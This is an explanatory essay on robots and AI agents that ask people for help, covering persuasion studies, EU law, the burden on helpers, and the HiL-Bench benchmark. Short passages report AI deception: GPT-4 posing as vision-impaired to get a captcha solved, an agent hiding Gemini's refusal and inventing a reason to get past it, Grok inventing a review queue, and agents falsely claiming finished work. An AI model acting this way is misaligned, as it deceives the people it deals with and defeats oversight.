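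All the askers in these experiments were people, so they don't show that the effect holds for machines. It's also unclear whose prediction would count, because a designer writes the request long before anyone hears it. The evidence is mixed on whether people find it awkward to refuse a machine. In Liang and colleagues' study, most people turned down an apparently autonomous robot that asked for directions. But some people in virtual reality felt obliged to help a robot that spoke to them, and an experiment in a mock kitchen produced much stronger discomfort.

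### Guilt and feigned distress

That experiment, reported in *Believing in BERT* (Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues, 2016), had 21 people make an omelette with three versions of a robot assistant. One version dropped an egg, apologised with an exaggerated sad face and, at the end, asked whether it had got the job. At least nine people didn't know how to answer. One thought he should say no but "felt really bad saying it". He recalled the robot looking sad when he turned it down, although it wasn't programmed to react at that point. Another told the robot yes, then chose a different version in the questionnaire. A third wrote "emotional blackmail" in his notes.

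The robot was asking for a job rather than for help, and nobody could refuse tactfully because it recognized only "yes" and "no". Still, it had shown the sad face several minutes before it asked the awkward question, so an emotional display can make a later request harder to refuse, even if the request is neutral.

Frederiksen, Fischer and Matarić (2024), in *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy*, tested the effect of a robot's distress more directly. They showed 220 people an online story about a robot whose sight fails while it is grocery shopping. At each of 24 steps, the robot asked for help and people clicked "yes" or "no". The robot described its problems neutrally, joked about them or sounded sad and frightened, with lines such as "It is so scary not to be able to see anything at all".

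People went longer without refusing the frightened version. The odds that someone would help at every step were 3.29 times as high as with the neutral version. The paper presents this as a ratio of probabilities, which overstates the effect. If 20% of people had helped the neutral robot at every step, about 45% would have done so for the frightened one, not 66%.

The total number of "yes" answers did not rise significantly, because people who had refused could start helping again. People also did not report more empathy for the frightened robot. The experiment is therefore better evidence that distress delays a refusal than that it produces more help, which here required only a click each time.

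A robot's distress had a clearer effect when it begged people not to do something. TechRadar's *could you be emotionally blackmailed by a cute robot* describes a German experiment in which a NAO robot told 43 people that it was afraid of the dark and asked them not to switch it off. Thirteen left it on, and the other 30 took twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot had not objected.

### False urgency

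Urgency gives people less time to think about a request. In *Improving Request Compliance through Robot Affect* (Moshkina, 2012), people inspected a mock accident site with a NAO robot as their guide. The lights went out, and the robot said the structure was unsafe and asked them to leave. In some sessions it also lowered its head, clenched its hands and spoke faster in a higher voice. In others it did all of this and also crouched and covered its face.

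People responded earlier and faster when the robot showed these signs, and they felt more nervous themselves after the most fearful version. The evidence is modest because the main analysis had 43 participants and an overall comparison of how quickly people reached a marker near the exit was only marginally significant (*p* < 0.09).

The fear suited the scenario, which was supposed to involve real danger. A delivery robot could behave the same way when the only risk is a late delivery. The line "I am going to be late", which a robot used in *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots*, is honest only if the robot has a deadline it might miss. If robots often exaggerate their urgency, people have less reason to hurry when one gives a genuine warning.

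### Gradual requests and personal questions

The foot-in-the-door technique begins with a small request, because someone who has agreed to one favour may find it harder to refuse the next. A robot could ask a passer-by the way to the laboratory, then ask them to walk with it, then to unlock the door. Lee and Liang (2019) tested the technique with a robot, and *A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025) cites their experiment as evidence that a robot's choice of persuasion strategy can increase compliance.

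Asking in stages isn't always manipulative. The robot that first said "Hi, can I ask for directions?" told people what was coming, and they could refuse at that point. The passer-by at the laboratory never had the chance to judge the whole favour. A designer can check whether a staged request is manipulative by asking whether the person would have agreed to the first step if they had known about the last.

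In Faber and colleagues' own experiment, 44 students thought they had finished when a robotic table rolled in with a tablet that invited them to fill in a 300-question personality questionnaire for no reward. They could stop after every 25 questions. The robot didn't speak, but 32 of them picked up the tablet. Those who met a table 95 cm high agreed to answer 133 questions on average, compared with 81 for a table 132 cm high.

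The difference was of borderline statistical significance (*p* = 0.05). The experiment also had no human asker for comparison, so it can't show whether people disclose more to a robot than to a person. When explaining their decision, the students said they wanted to help or were curious, and none mentioned the robot's height. If the effect is real, a robot's shape can influence how much people reveal without their noticing.

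A robot can also use personal information to get more help. In *Increasing Helpfulness towards a Robot by Emotional Adaption to the User*, Kühnlenz, Sosnowski and colleagues from the project behind IURO, the robot that asked for directions in Munich, drew on a social psychology theory about situations that people can easily leave. The theory predicts that people will stay if they feel both sympathy and a sense of having something in common, but not if they feel only sympathy.

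In an experiment with 84 people, a robot head asked some of them about their mood and replied "me too" before they played a guessing game together. The robot could also adjust its face and tone of voice to match the person's mood. Saying "me too" significantly increased people's helpfulness. But the claim was false, since the robot had no mood, and it fails the test if people would have helped less had they known that the robot would say "me too" to anyone.

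### A robot at the dormitory door

Some requests mislead people about who is asking or why. In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues placed a small wheeled robot outside two locked Harvard dormitories, where it asked, "Would you let me in?" A hidden operator drove it and typed its lines. Signs at the doors told residents not to let others follow them in, and less than a week before the study, students had received an email about thieves who got in this way.

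In one version, the robot was plain and gave no reason. In another, it carried a box of cookies and the logo of an invented company, Robot Grub, and added, "I am making a delivery." For comparison, the plain robot sometimes stood inside and asked people to let it out. These are the shares of individuals and groups who helped:

| | People alone | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot, asking to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
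| Plain robot, asking to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Robot Grub, asking to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The robot got in on 37 of 61 attempts. People who were alone let it in four times as often when it was disguised. Without the disguise, many of them walked past because they couldn't tell what it was for. The experiment can't separate the effect of the logo and cookies from the effect of the stated reason, because the robot always used them together. Booth and colleagues conclude that individuals were as likely to let the robot in as out, but with only 26 people they could easily have missed a real difference.

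Groups let the robot in more often than their size alone would explain. If each person had independently let the plain robot in 19% of the time, about 34% of pairs and 56% of groups of four would have let it in. Booth and colleagues suggest that people felt reassured by each other's presence. Some groups also laughed about how odd or "cool" the robot was, so opening the door may have been part of the fun.

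In 15 of the 72 trials, people mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. People helped in 51% of the other trials. This difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.078), and the interviews may have exaggerated it. According to the paper, the researchers asked people who helped what concerns they had, but asked those who refused why they had. Some helpers may have thought of a bomb only when asked about concerns.

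Booth and colleagues call the results overtrust, the belief that the robot won't deceive people or put them at risk. People who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to help. But trust wasn't the only motive, as one woman let the robot in just to share a video of it. The problem also isn't limited to robots. In an American government test in 1999, undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

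The experiment shows how little proof people required. One group asked the robot whether it had a card for the door. The robot ignored the question and repeated its request, and the group let it in. Booth and colleagues also describe an experiment by Robinette and colleagues, in which all 26 participants followed a robot during a simulated emergency, even though it had earlier taken some of them on an obviously roundabout route. Several said they had trusted its illuminated sign, which read "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT".

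A logo and a stated reason make a robot's honest request easier to understand, but a dishonest operator can copy both. So even a robot with a real delivery should not ask strangers to let it through a locked door. It can ask the person who ordered the food to come down, since that person knows whether a delivery is due.

### Software agents that mislead helpers

Software agents can hide who is asking more easily than robots can, because the helper sees only text. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 got a hired worker to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots. It did so by telling the worker that it was a person with a vision impairment.

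*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of real cases, describes a similar incident in which the helper was an AI system. Google's Gemini refused an agent's request for a transcription. Without telling its user about the refusal, the agent rewrote the request to say that the transcription was for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini accepted the false reason.

Agents have also misled people about what happens to their help. *Scheming in the wild* reports that for months xAI's Grok told people who had suggested edits to the online encyclopedia Grokipedia that their edits were in a review queue. Grok gave them ticket numbers and waiting times of 48 to 72 hours, but the queue did not exist. They might have stopped suggesting edits if they had known that nobody was reviewing them. Individual cases like these show that agents can mislead helpers, but not how often they do.

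*Trilemma* tracks a subtler tactic, in which an agent offers the other side a favour from its user, such as help with a review. The offer is honest only if the user has agreed to the favour or authorised the agent to promise it.

### The dispute over emotional displays

Researchers disagree about whether a robot deceives people merely by looking sad. Moshkina treats emotional expressions as signals. Among people, sadness communicates a need for help and fear warns of danger, and observers can recognize either at a glance. A sad face on a stuck robot would then work like a warning light that passers-by already know how to read.

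A robot's sad face seems to express a feeling that the robot may not have. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intends it to, because deception depends on the false belief it creates. One such belief is that the robot is sentient. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* quotes the researcher Christoph Bartneck as saying, "The robots of today do not care."

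*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) grades designs by how humanlike they are and how much agency and selfhood they suggest. It advises designers not to add human traits by default or use them to exploit people for profit.

One way to judge whether a robot's display is acceptable is to ask whether the person would still help if they knew what triggered it. Suppose a delivery robot stuck at a kerb shows a sad face, and a passer-by pushes it free. The face appears whenever the robot's wheels turn without moving it. If she would have pushed it even knowing this, the face only told her that something was wrong. Otherwise, it got her help by making her think that the robot was suffering.

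There is little evidence about which reaction is more common. In a pilot study by Frederiksen and colleagues, 87% of the people who helped said they felt sorry for the robot. But people also feel sorry for film characters they know aren't real. A researcher could test this by telling half the passers-by how the face works and comparing how many in each half help.

For now, a designer can avoid the problem by having the robot display "I'm stuck, please push", which tells people what to do without making any claim about feelings.

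The test works less well for guilt. The man who wrote "emotional blackmail" understood what was happening but still felt the pressure. For requests that use guilt, a designer also has to ask whether the person would still agree if refusing were easy.

### Legal rules

The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since 2 February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to the point of materially distorting someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. A robot that lies to get a lift button pressed would rarely cause enough harm to break these rules, but one that lies to get into a dormitory and steal might.

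Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required providers to make sure people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It may be obvious with a driverless delivery robot, but it usually isn't with an agent that emails a stranger for information. The rule doesn't require the system to say who it works for or why it is asking for help, so an autonomous version of Robot Grub could comply and still deceive the people at the door.

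The Act also affects robots that adapt to people's moods. It bans systems in workplaces and schools that infer emotions from faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, whoever uses such a system must tell the people exposed to it. Kühnlenz and colleagues had people report their own moods but planned to add automatic recognition later. An office robot that used such recognition to decide when to say "me too" would probably be illegal in the EU.

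### Developers' rules

Anthropic's constitution for Claude is stricter than the Act in some respects, because its rules apply even without significant harm. It tells Claude not to lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, even with white lies, and not to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Claude may appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, which is close to the test used here.

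OpenAI's Model Spec of April 2025 told models not to mislead the user by making false statements or deliberately withholding information that would change the user's understanding. This rule gives less guidance about bystanders, whom an agent might mislead for the user's benefit.

Models don't always follow such rules. *Scheming in the wild* lists a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that falsely claimed to have saved files, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking, which considered ways to fake completing a test. An operator whose agent contacts strangers should therefore keep the agent's messages and check whether the reasons in them are true.

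## The burden on people who are asked

Pressing a lift button for a robot takes a few seconds, and few people would mind doing it once. The total is much larger for a company with a big fleet. If 1,000 robots each make 10 requests a day, and each request takes 30 seconds of somebody's time, then:

1,000 × 10 × 30 s = 300,000 s ≈ 83 hours a day

That is about as much time as ten full-time employees work in a day. Fleets of this size exist. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) describes an American operator with more than 2,000 delivery robots. Ten requests a day is an assumption, however, and the total leaves out refusals. If three people refuse for each one who helps, and each refusal takes ten seconds, the total doubles to 167 hours.

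No single robot's planner accounts for this total. Each planner compares its own errand with half a minute of one person's time, and the comparison nearly always favors asking. It also has no record of how many other robots have already asked the same person. The 10,000 requests would take half a minute each from 10,000 different people, but if they go to 500 people who work beside busy lifts and crossings, each gets 20 requests and loses ten minutes a day. A rule that lets each robot ask a person only once a day wouldn't prevent this, because 20 different robots may pass the same desk. Requests from software agents can add up in the same way, and their users may develop approval fatigue.

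### Whether helping a robot is unpaid work

Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss (2022), in *With a Little Help of Humans*, studied people who helped Starship Technologies' delivery robots in Tallinn, Estonia. In December 2021, Dobrosovestnova watched the robots for one to two hours on each of four days and saw five acts of help. In three cases, passers-by freed a robot from snow. In the other two, someone moved an electric scooter out of a robot's way and someone pressed the button at a crossing.

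Dobrosovestnova (2025) describes the study more fully in her doctoral thesis, *Inconsequential Encounters*. She also collected 194 social media posts about the robots. Most were affectionate, but one called the help "Crowd-sourced free labor", and another writer wondered whether the request came from the robot or from "a low-wage worker asking remotely". The study is too small to show how often robots need help, especially as heavy snow covered the streets on two of the four days.

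This help could count as work even though the people giving it aren't employees. Dobrosovestnova discusses one definition of work as whatever produces economic value. By that definition, a push that gets a delivery moving again is work, because it adds slightly to the company's income, and the company pays nothing for it. On this view, if the robot turns the push into a game, the company is still getting free work, and the game makes that harder to notice.

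Research on invisible labour raises a similar concern. Gray and Suri call the hidden human labour that supports apparently automated systems "ghost work" (cited in Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*). A robot that looks autonomous because strangers keep freeing it fits this description, although ghost workers, unlike these strangers, usually get some pay.

*Helping-as-Work and Helping-as-Care* (Dobrosovestnova and Reinboth, 2023) also describes a second view, in which people help because they care about the robot or about other people. Some posts from Tallinn treated helping as a moral duty. The city's police once stopped traffic so that a robot could cross, then asked the public to be "humane towards the robots, too", according to Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn*. Yu and colleagues suggest that such "casual collaborations"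 could become a basis for robots to fit into society.

Help can be both care and work, as it is for a nurse who cares deeply about patients and still expects a salary. If people enjoy freeing a stuck delivery robot, that is a good reason to let them, but it doesn't settle whether a company may rely on them to do it. That depends largely on what would happen if everyone stopped helping. If deliveries would continue with a few delays, the help is closer to a courtesy, but if the company would have to hire staff, it is using strangers' time to save on wages.

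Starship seems to have been closer to the first case. In August 2022, one of its developers told Dobrosovestnova that the company routes its robots to avoid crossings with push buttons, even when the detour adds five minutes, because it can't count on somebody being there and willing to help. But the company also added spoken requests for help after seeing how often people assisted its robots. The developer also imagined working out the times of day when enough people pass a crossing for a robot to ask them for help. If the company planned its routes around those people, it would be much harder to call their help a courtesy.

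Unpaid help can also hide problems from developers. In some of the Estonian posts, people advised against helping because developers need to find out where their robots get stuck. Helping can also make things worse, since a Starship robot may lose track of its position when somebody lifts it.

### Who bears most of the burden

People who work near robots get more than their share of requests. A receptionist who sits by the lift can't avoid a robot the way a pedestrian can by taking another street. In the Tallinn shops and cafés that Dobrosovestnova visited, the staff who served customers at the till also took on receiving the robots' orders and loading them. The shop, not the robot company, pays for that time.

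Robots can delay people with disabilities, and sometimes endanger them, without asking them for anything. In 2019, a robot in Pittsburgh blocked a wheelchair user's way onto the pavement after she had crossed a busy junction, leaving her in the road, according to Policy Options. The University of Pittsburgh paused its tests of Starship's robots after a student in a wheelchair reported that one had trapped her at a kerb ramp. FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot* adds that the robots apparently waited on such ramps before crossing. Most pedestrians could have stepped over the kerb, but the student needed the ramp to get onto the pavement.

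Girma (2020), who is Deafblind, describes stopping with her guide dog in front of a robot. She hoped the robot would recognise a pedestrian and roll away, but it stayed about a foot from the dog's nose.

In September 2025, a widely shared video showed a Serve Robotics robot in Los Angeles repeatedly getting in the way of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was riding a mobility scooter. According to Rojas, the company said a safety system meant to make the robot yield to pedestrians had instead made it obstruct him. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports that people online accused Chaney of staging the incident for a lawsuit and that he received death threats. His treatment may discourage others from complaining, so an operator that counts complaints will probably underestimate the problem.

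A robot that stops to ask for help can block a ramp in the same way, although these robots were not asking for help. Individual cases don't show how common such obstructions are. Policy Options cites a five-day study at Northern Arizona University in 2021 that recorded 40 dangerous near-misses between robots and pedestrians, most of them the robots' fault. That figure comes from a single campus and covers all pedestrians.

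A fleet can also block a path that one robot would leave open. In Chicago in late summer 2026, several Coco delivery robots changed their routes at the same time as they left their station and crowded together on the pavement. Coco blamed a deployment error and apologised, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

Robots could provide some benefit in return to the people who share the pavement with them. *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coco planned to send data on obstacles to BlindSquare, an app for blind pedestrians. *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (Next City, 2026) describes cities that are considering using revenue and data from the robots to improve pavements. Neither measure helps someone while a robot is blocking their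 way.

### Paying people to help

Waymo's driverless taxis can't drive off if a passenger leaves a door open. In Atlanta, Waymo and the delivery platform DoorDash began a trial that paid nearby delivery drivers to close the doors. *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid* (Gioino, 2026) describes an offer of $6.25, plus $5 on completion. In Los Angeles, workers reported getting up to $24 per door through Honk, an app that normally arranges towing.

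At $20 an hour, half a minute of a passer-by's time is worth about 17 cents, but the Atlanta driver gets $11.25. Most of that pays for the journey, since the push itself takes seconds. Asking a passer-by is so tempting because it saves the company the cost of the journey.

Paying helpers also gives the company a reason to fix the problem. If powered doors added $1,000 to the price of a car, the company would recover that money after about 90 jobs at the Atlanta rate. It would save nothing on help if pedestrians already closed the doors for free. The two companies called open doors a "rare event" in a statement to 404 Media (*Waymo Is Getting DoorDashers to Close Doors on Self Driving Cars*), so the saving per car may be small.

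People who are paid to help don't always earn much. Workers can spend up to an hour looking for a car, according to a Washington Post report that Gioino cites. An Atlanta driver who took an hour would earn $11.25, before paying for fuel. But refusing is often easier for the driver than for a passer-by, because the driver sees the offer and the task beforehand and can decline without facing anyone.

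### Errands for software agents

RentAHuman is a website where software agents can hire people for errands, such as checking an address or delivering a parcel. Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched it on 1 February 2026, and it soon had nearly 600,000 registered workers, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. JURIST's legal commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that the platform later claimed more than 776,000.

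There was far less work than these numbers suggest. On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 public job listings, which offered 12,049 places at a median pay of $25 per worker. People had filled only 0.8% of the places according to one of their tables, or 2.4% according to a count elsewhere in the paper. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 had no worker assigned.

One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page for a job and sent a screenshot, but whoever posted the job never accepted his application or paid him. The platform's rules make this possible because workers get paid only when the agent is satisfied, as heise online's *Rent a human* explains.

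Other accounts are also sceptical, though they are weaker evidence. Artificial Studio (2026), a software company, relays an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit that found no completed jobs and 400,000 fake profiles. *RentAHuman Platform Review* (speckx) summarises one writer's trial, in which most of the tasks involved promoting AI start-ups. Rentahuman now describes live projects that include collecting data for robotics companies and running a laundromat with an AI manager, so it may have found more real work since February. The number of registrations doesn't show how much real work there is, because signing up takes almost no effort.

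It is also unclear how many of the employers are agents. Mehta and Deshkumar traced about a third of the listings to software connections, which people can also use, and the rest to the ordinary website. The platform's data labelled nearly all the listings "human", including every one that came through a software connection. Workers therefore had no reliable way to tell whether a person or an agent was hiring them.

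They may also not know what a task is for. JURIST describes a scenario in which someone tells an agent to find out a person's daily routine, and the agent splits the job into small errands for different workers. Each worker observes one ordinary fact, and only the agent and its user know the whole routine. A passer-by who presses a lift button for a robot can at least see what the help is for, because the robot gets into the lift.

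The law doesn't yet settle who is responsible. An agent isn't a legal person, so a worker who doesn't get paid might have to pursue the agent's developer, the account holder or the platform. JURIST points out that if a task turns out to be criminal, the worker may not have known its purpose and the user may never have seen the agent's instruction. The more exactly an agent dictates how workers do a job, the stronger the argument that they are employees. A platform could reduce these problems by naming a responsible person or company on every listing, stating the task's purpose and holding the payment so that a poster can't take the work without paying.

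### Remote operators

A company can avoid asking strangers by having its own staff help remotely. Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean delivery platform Baemin, does this with its robots in Seoul. Figures it published on 2 December 2026 show that the robots covered 99.2% of their distance without human intervention (Lee, 2026, *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*). The service has grown from four robots to more than 20 since February 2025. One operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three, and interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their original level.

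At about 7,000 km a month, the remaining 0.8% is roughly 56 km. Distance is a poor measure of how often the robots need help, though, because a robot stuck at a kerb isn't covering any. The company's figures don't support the claim in the headline of Rojas's article that remote staff steer the robots through every crossing. They also don't show how often pedestrians had to help or step aside. In an internal survey, 93% of about 1,400 people who got deliveries were satisfied with the service, but the company didn't survey people who walked past the robots.

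In Russia, Yandex tells passers-by not to move its stuck robots by hand, because they are heavy. The robots call a remote operator, and a QR code lets people contact support, according to НИА Нижний Новгород's *Нижегородцам объясняли, нужно ли помогать застрявшим роботам-доставщикам* (2026). This spares people the effort and the risk of injury. But a blind pedestrian may not find the code, so a robot blocking someone's way also needs to respond to speech.

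Remote help can fail when many machines need it at once. Suppose one operator looks after 20 robots and each needs two minutes of help an hour, which makes 40 minutes of work that the operator can manage. If a power cut means each robot needs ten minutes instead, the operator gets 200 minutes of work in an hour and most of the robots have to wait.

When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up. The company acknowledged in a statement quoted by Gioino that the delays had added to congestion. More than 1,500 of the cars stalled and needed human assistance, which slowed the emergency services, according to the New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center.

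### Robots that need less help

Better hardware can remove the need for some requests. A car with self-closing doors never needs a driver to come and shut them. A robot can call a lift itself if it has an arm, or if the building's owner connects it to the lift's controls.

Arlt, Reister and colleagues, in *A Humanoid Robot Asks Humans for Help to Navigate Elevators*, gave their robot ARMAR-7 the ability to press the buttons itself and to ask for help only when it can't proceed alone. In simulation, they compared this with a robot that never asks and one that, like CoBot-2, always needs someone else to press the button. They ran each of seven situations 20 times. These are some of the success rates:

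| | Never asks | Always asks | Asks only when necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else there | 95% | 0% | 90% |
| One person blocking the buttons | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| Several people coming and going | 0% | 85% | 55% |
| Average of all seven situations | 47% | 65% | 91% |

The combined approach did best overall, but when several people were around, always asking did better. The simulated people cooperated whenever they could, which real people may not do. The real robot's button presses worked only about half the time, and the researchers had to hold the lift doors open by hand. The robot couldn't tell whether a press had worked, so it still needed a person after a failed one.

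A robot can cause people more trouble by avoiding a request for help than by making one. When somebody was standing at the buttons, the robot asked them to move aside so that it could press one itself. In the simulation, this took about 15 seconds longer than asking the person to press it. The person would also have to step away and wait for the slow robot. A robot should therefore sometimes ask for help even when it can press the button itself.

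### Keeping the burden within limits

Only the operator can see every request its fleet makes, so it should count them. It could give each robot's planner a penalty for asking that rises with the number of requests the fleet has made nearby that day. The twentieth robot to reach a lift hall would then take a longer route or call the operator's staff, even though it had never asked anyone there before.

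A weekly limit on requests to each helper can work in an office. On a public street, robots would have to recognise people's faces to apply one, which would be a worse imposition than the requests. A limit for each place, such as four requests an hour at any one crossing, would avoid this. Where several companies' robots share a pavement, the city would have to set the limit, because the total could be too high even if each company kept to its own limit.

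Payment makes the most sense when somebody has to travel, do heavy work or help regularly. Few people would want to fill in a form to collect 17 cents for pressing a button. But if a receptionist helps robots 20 times a day, the operator could pay the employer for that time, and the employer could count the help as part of the receptionist's job.

Robots that ask passers-by for help also need staff they can contact when nobody helps. CoBot-2, for example, could contact its research group. The company that runs the robots has to plan for days when many get stuck at once, by keeping extra people on call and having a way to take robots off the street before a storm.

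A robot should move clear of ramps, doorways and narrow stretches of pavement before it asks for help. It should wait for traffic beside a kerb ramp, not on it. A robot with jammed wheels can't move aside, so if one is blocking a ramp, the operator should send someone to it first, even if another stuck robot is carrying a more urgent order.

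## How to measure whether an agent asks well

Suppose two agents have to count the "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database, but nobody has told them how short a stop must be to count as quick. One asks the user, who says 23 seconds. The other correctly guesses 23 seconds. A test that checks only the final count gives both agents full marks, although the second will probably get the next task like this wrong.

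Allowing several attempts, as pass@3 does, makes this worse. If a guess is right one time in four, an agent that never asks will still solve the task in at least one of three attempts 58% of the time. Task success also hides over-asking, since an agent that asks the user fifty questions before counting the pit stops still gets full marks.

A success check can penalise an agent for stopping when it should. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different types of user, describes a cost-conscious user who wanted a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. The agent stopped before sending it, as the user had asked, and the automatic check gave it zero because the offer was unfinished. The user rated this agent 2 out of 5, but an agent running on a different model got 5 out of 5 after also stopping before sending the offer, so satisfaction ratings can't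 replace a success check either.

### How HiL-Bench works

In April 2026, the data company Scale AI released HiL-Bench, a benchmark designed to separate asking from guessing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, describe its 300 tasks. Half are repairs to real software and half are questions that the agent answers by writing a database query. Specialists edited each task to create three to five blockers, which are gaps that the agent cannot fill by searching or reasoning and must ask about. There are 1,131 blockers in all:

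- In 42% of them, a necessary detail is missing, such as the time limit for a quick pit stop.
- In 36%, the request has several reasonable meanings. "Countries in the Middle East", for example, can cover different lists.
- In 22%, the instructions contradict each other, as when a question about schools in northern California names schools in the south.

The answer to a blocker has to be specific and hard to guess, so the specialists could not use a common default that an experienced developer might guess, such as three retries after an error. Trinh and colleagues then tested each task with and without the answers. Models that could not ask were allowed to solve it at most 5% of the time, and at least one model given all the answers had to solve it nearly 90% of the time. These checks do more than any scoring formula to stop lucky guesses from counting as successes.

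Agents discover most blockers only during the work. Trinh and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and letting it ask questions but not look at the databases. It resolved 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases. An agent therefore can't do well by asking all its questions at the start.

A language model, Llama 3.3, plays the person who answers. It compares each question with the list of blockers for that task and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". When the researchers compared it with human judges, it accepted 91% of the questions it should have accepted, so it sometimes rejects a good question.

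If an agent asks about two blockers in one question, it gets the answer to only one. This keeps the scoring simple but discourages agents from combining questions, even though doing so would save real users time.

### Ask-F1

HiL-Bench scores questions with Ask-F1, which combines two shares:

precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

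Suppose a task has five blockers. An agent asks 50 questions, four of which are relevant and resolve four blockers. Its precision is 8% and its recall is 80%, so:

Ask-F1 = 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ (0.08 + 0.80) = 14.5%

An ordinary average of 8% and 80% would be 44%, which would make asking about everything look like a reasonable strategy. The formula used here, the harmonic mean, stays close to the lower of the two numbers. These are the scores for other agents on the same task:

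| Questions asked | Relevant | Blockers resolved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 4 of 5 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 4 | 4 of 5 | 50% | 80% | 61.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 of 5 | 100% | 80% | 88.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 100% | 20% | 33.3% |

The agent that asked one good question and left four blockers unresolved scores more than twice as high as the one that asked 50. Whether that ranking is right depends on how much each question bothers the user and how much harm a wrong result does, but Ask-F1 uses the same balance for every task. It also doesn't penalise repetition, because an agent that asks the same useful question three times is counted as asking three relevant questions.

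### The first results

Trinh and colleagues tested four models, giving each the same tools and telling it that a knowledgeable person was available. The first two columns of figures are pass@3 scores:

| Tasks and model | All answers supplied | Agent must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
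| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

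(The paper's text gives the best scores as 38% and 12%. The figures here are from its table of results.)

Task success drops steeply partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass, so it can resolve most blockers and still fail most tasks. If it has a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, and these chances are independent, it has a 14% chance of resolving all four in one attempt and a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks.

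The two measures can also rank models differently. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most but had the lowest Ask-F1, because only about a quarter of its questions were relevant. A user who wants the repair done might still prefer Claude, unless they have to answer all its questions themselves.

Recall was below 40% for every model on the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much about ordinary programming practice that they fill in missing details with whatever is usual. A database question about "overcrowded" schools depends on one organisation's own definition, so the missing detail is easier to recognise.

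### How the models failed

The researchers had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. OpenAI's models rarely detected that anything was missing and asked fewer than two questions per task on average. When GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges, for instance, it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another task, it used a database column that did not exist, according to the documentation.

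Gemini asked more often but less precisely. On the database tasks it asked 6.6 questions on average, and many were too broad to get an answer. Claude was the only model that sometimes stated outright that a task was impossible, but it then submitted an answer anyway.

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a short summary for Scale, reports that Claude did this in 45% of its "alignment failures", meaning those in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. That is 9 of 20 failures, all on database tasks and in attempts where Claude had no way to ask anyone. When it could ask, the count was 8 of 20. Claude was still at fault, since it could have reported the problem instead of submitting an answer, but these counts are weak evidence for a general pattern.

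### Training a model to ask

The researchers also trained Qwen3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by practising and receiving rewards. The model gained 0.3 for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found.

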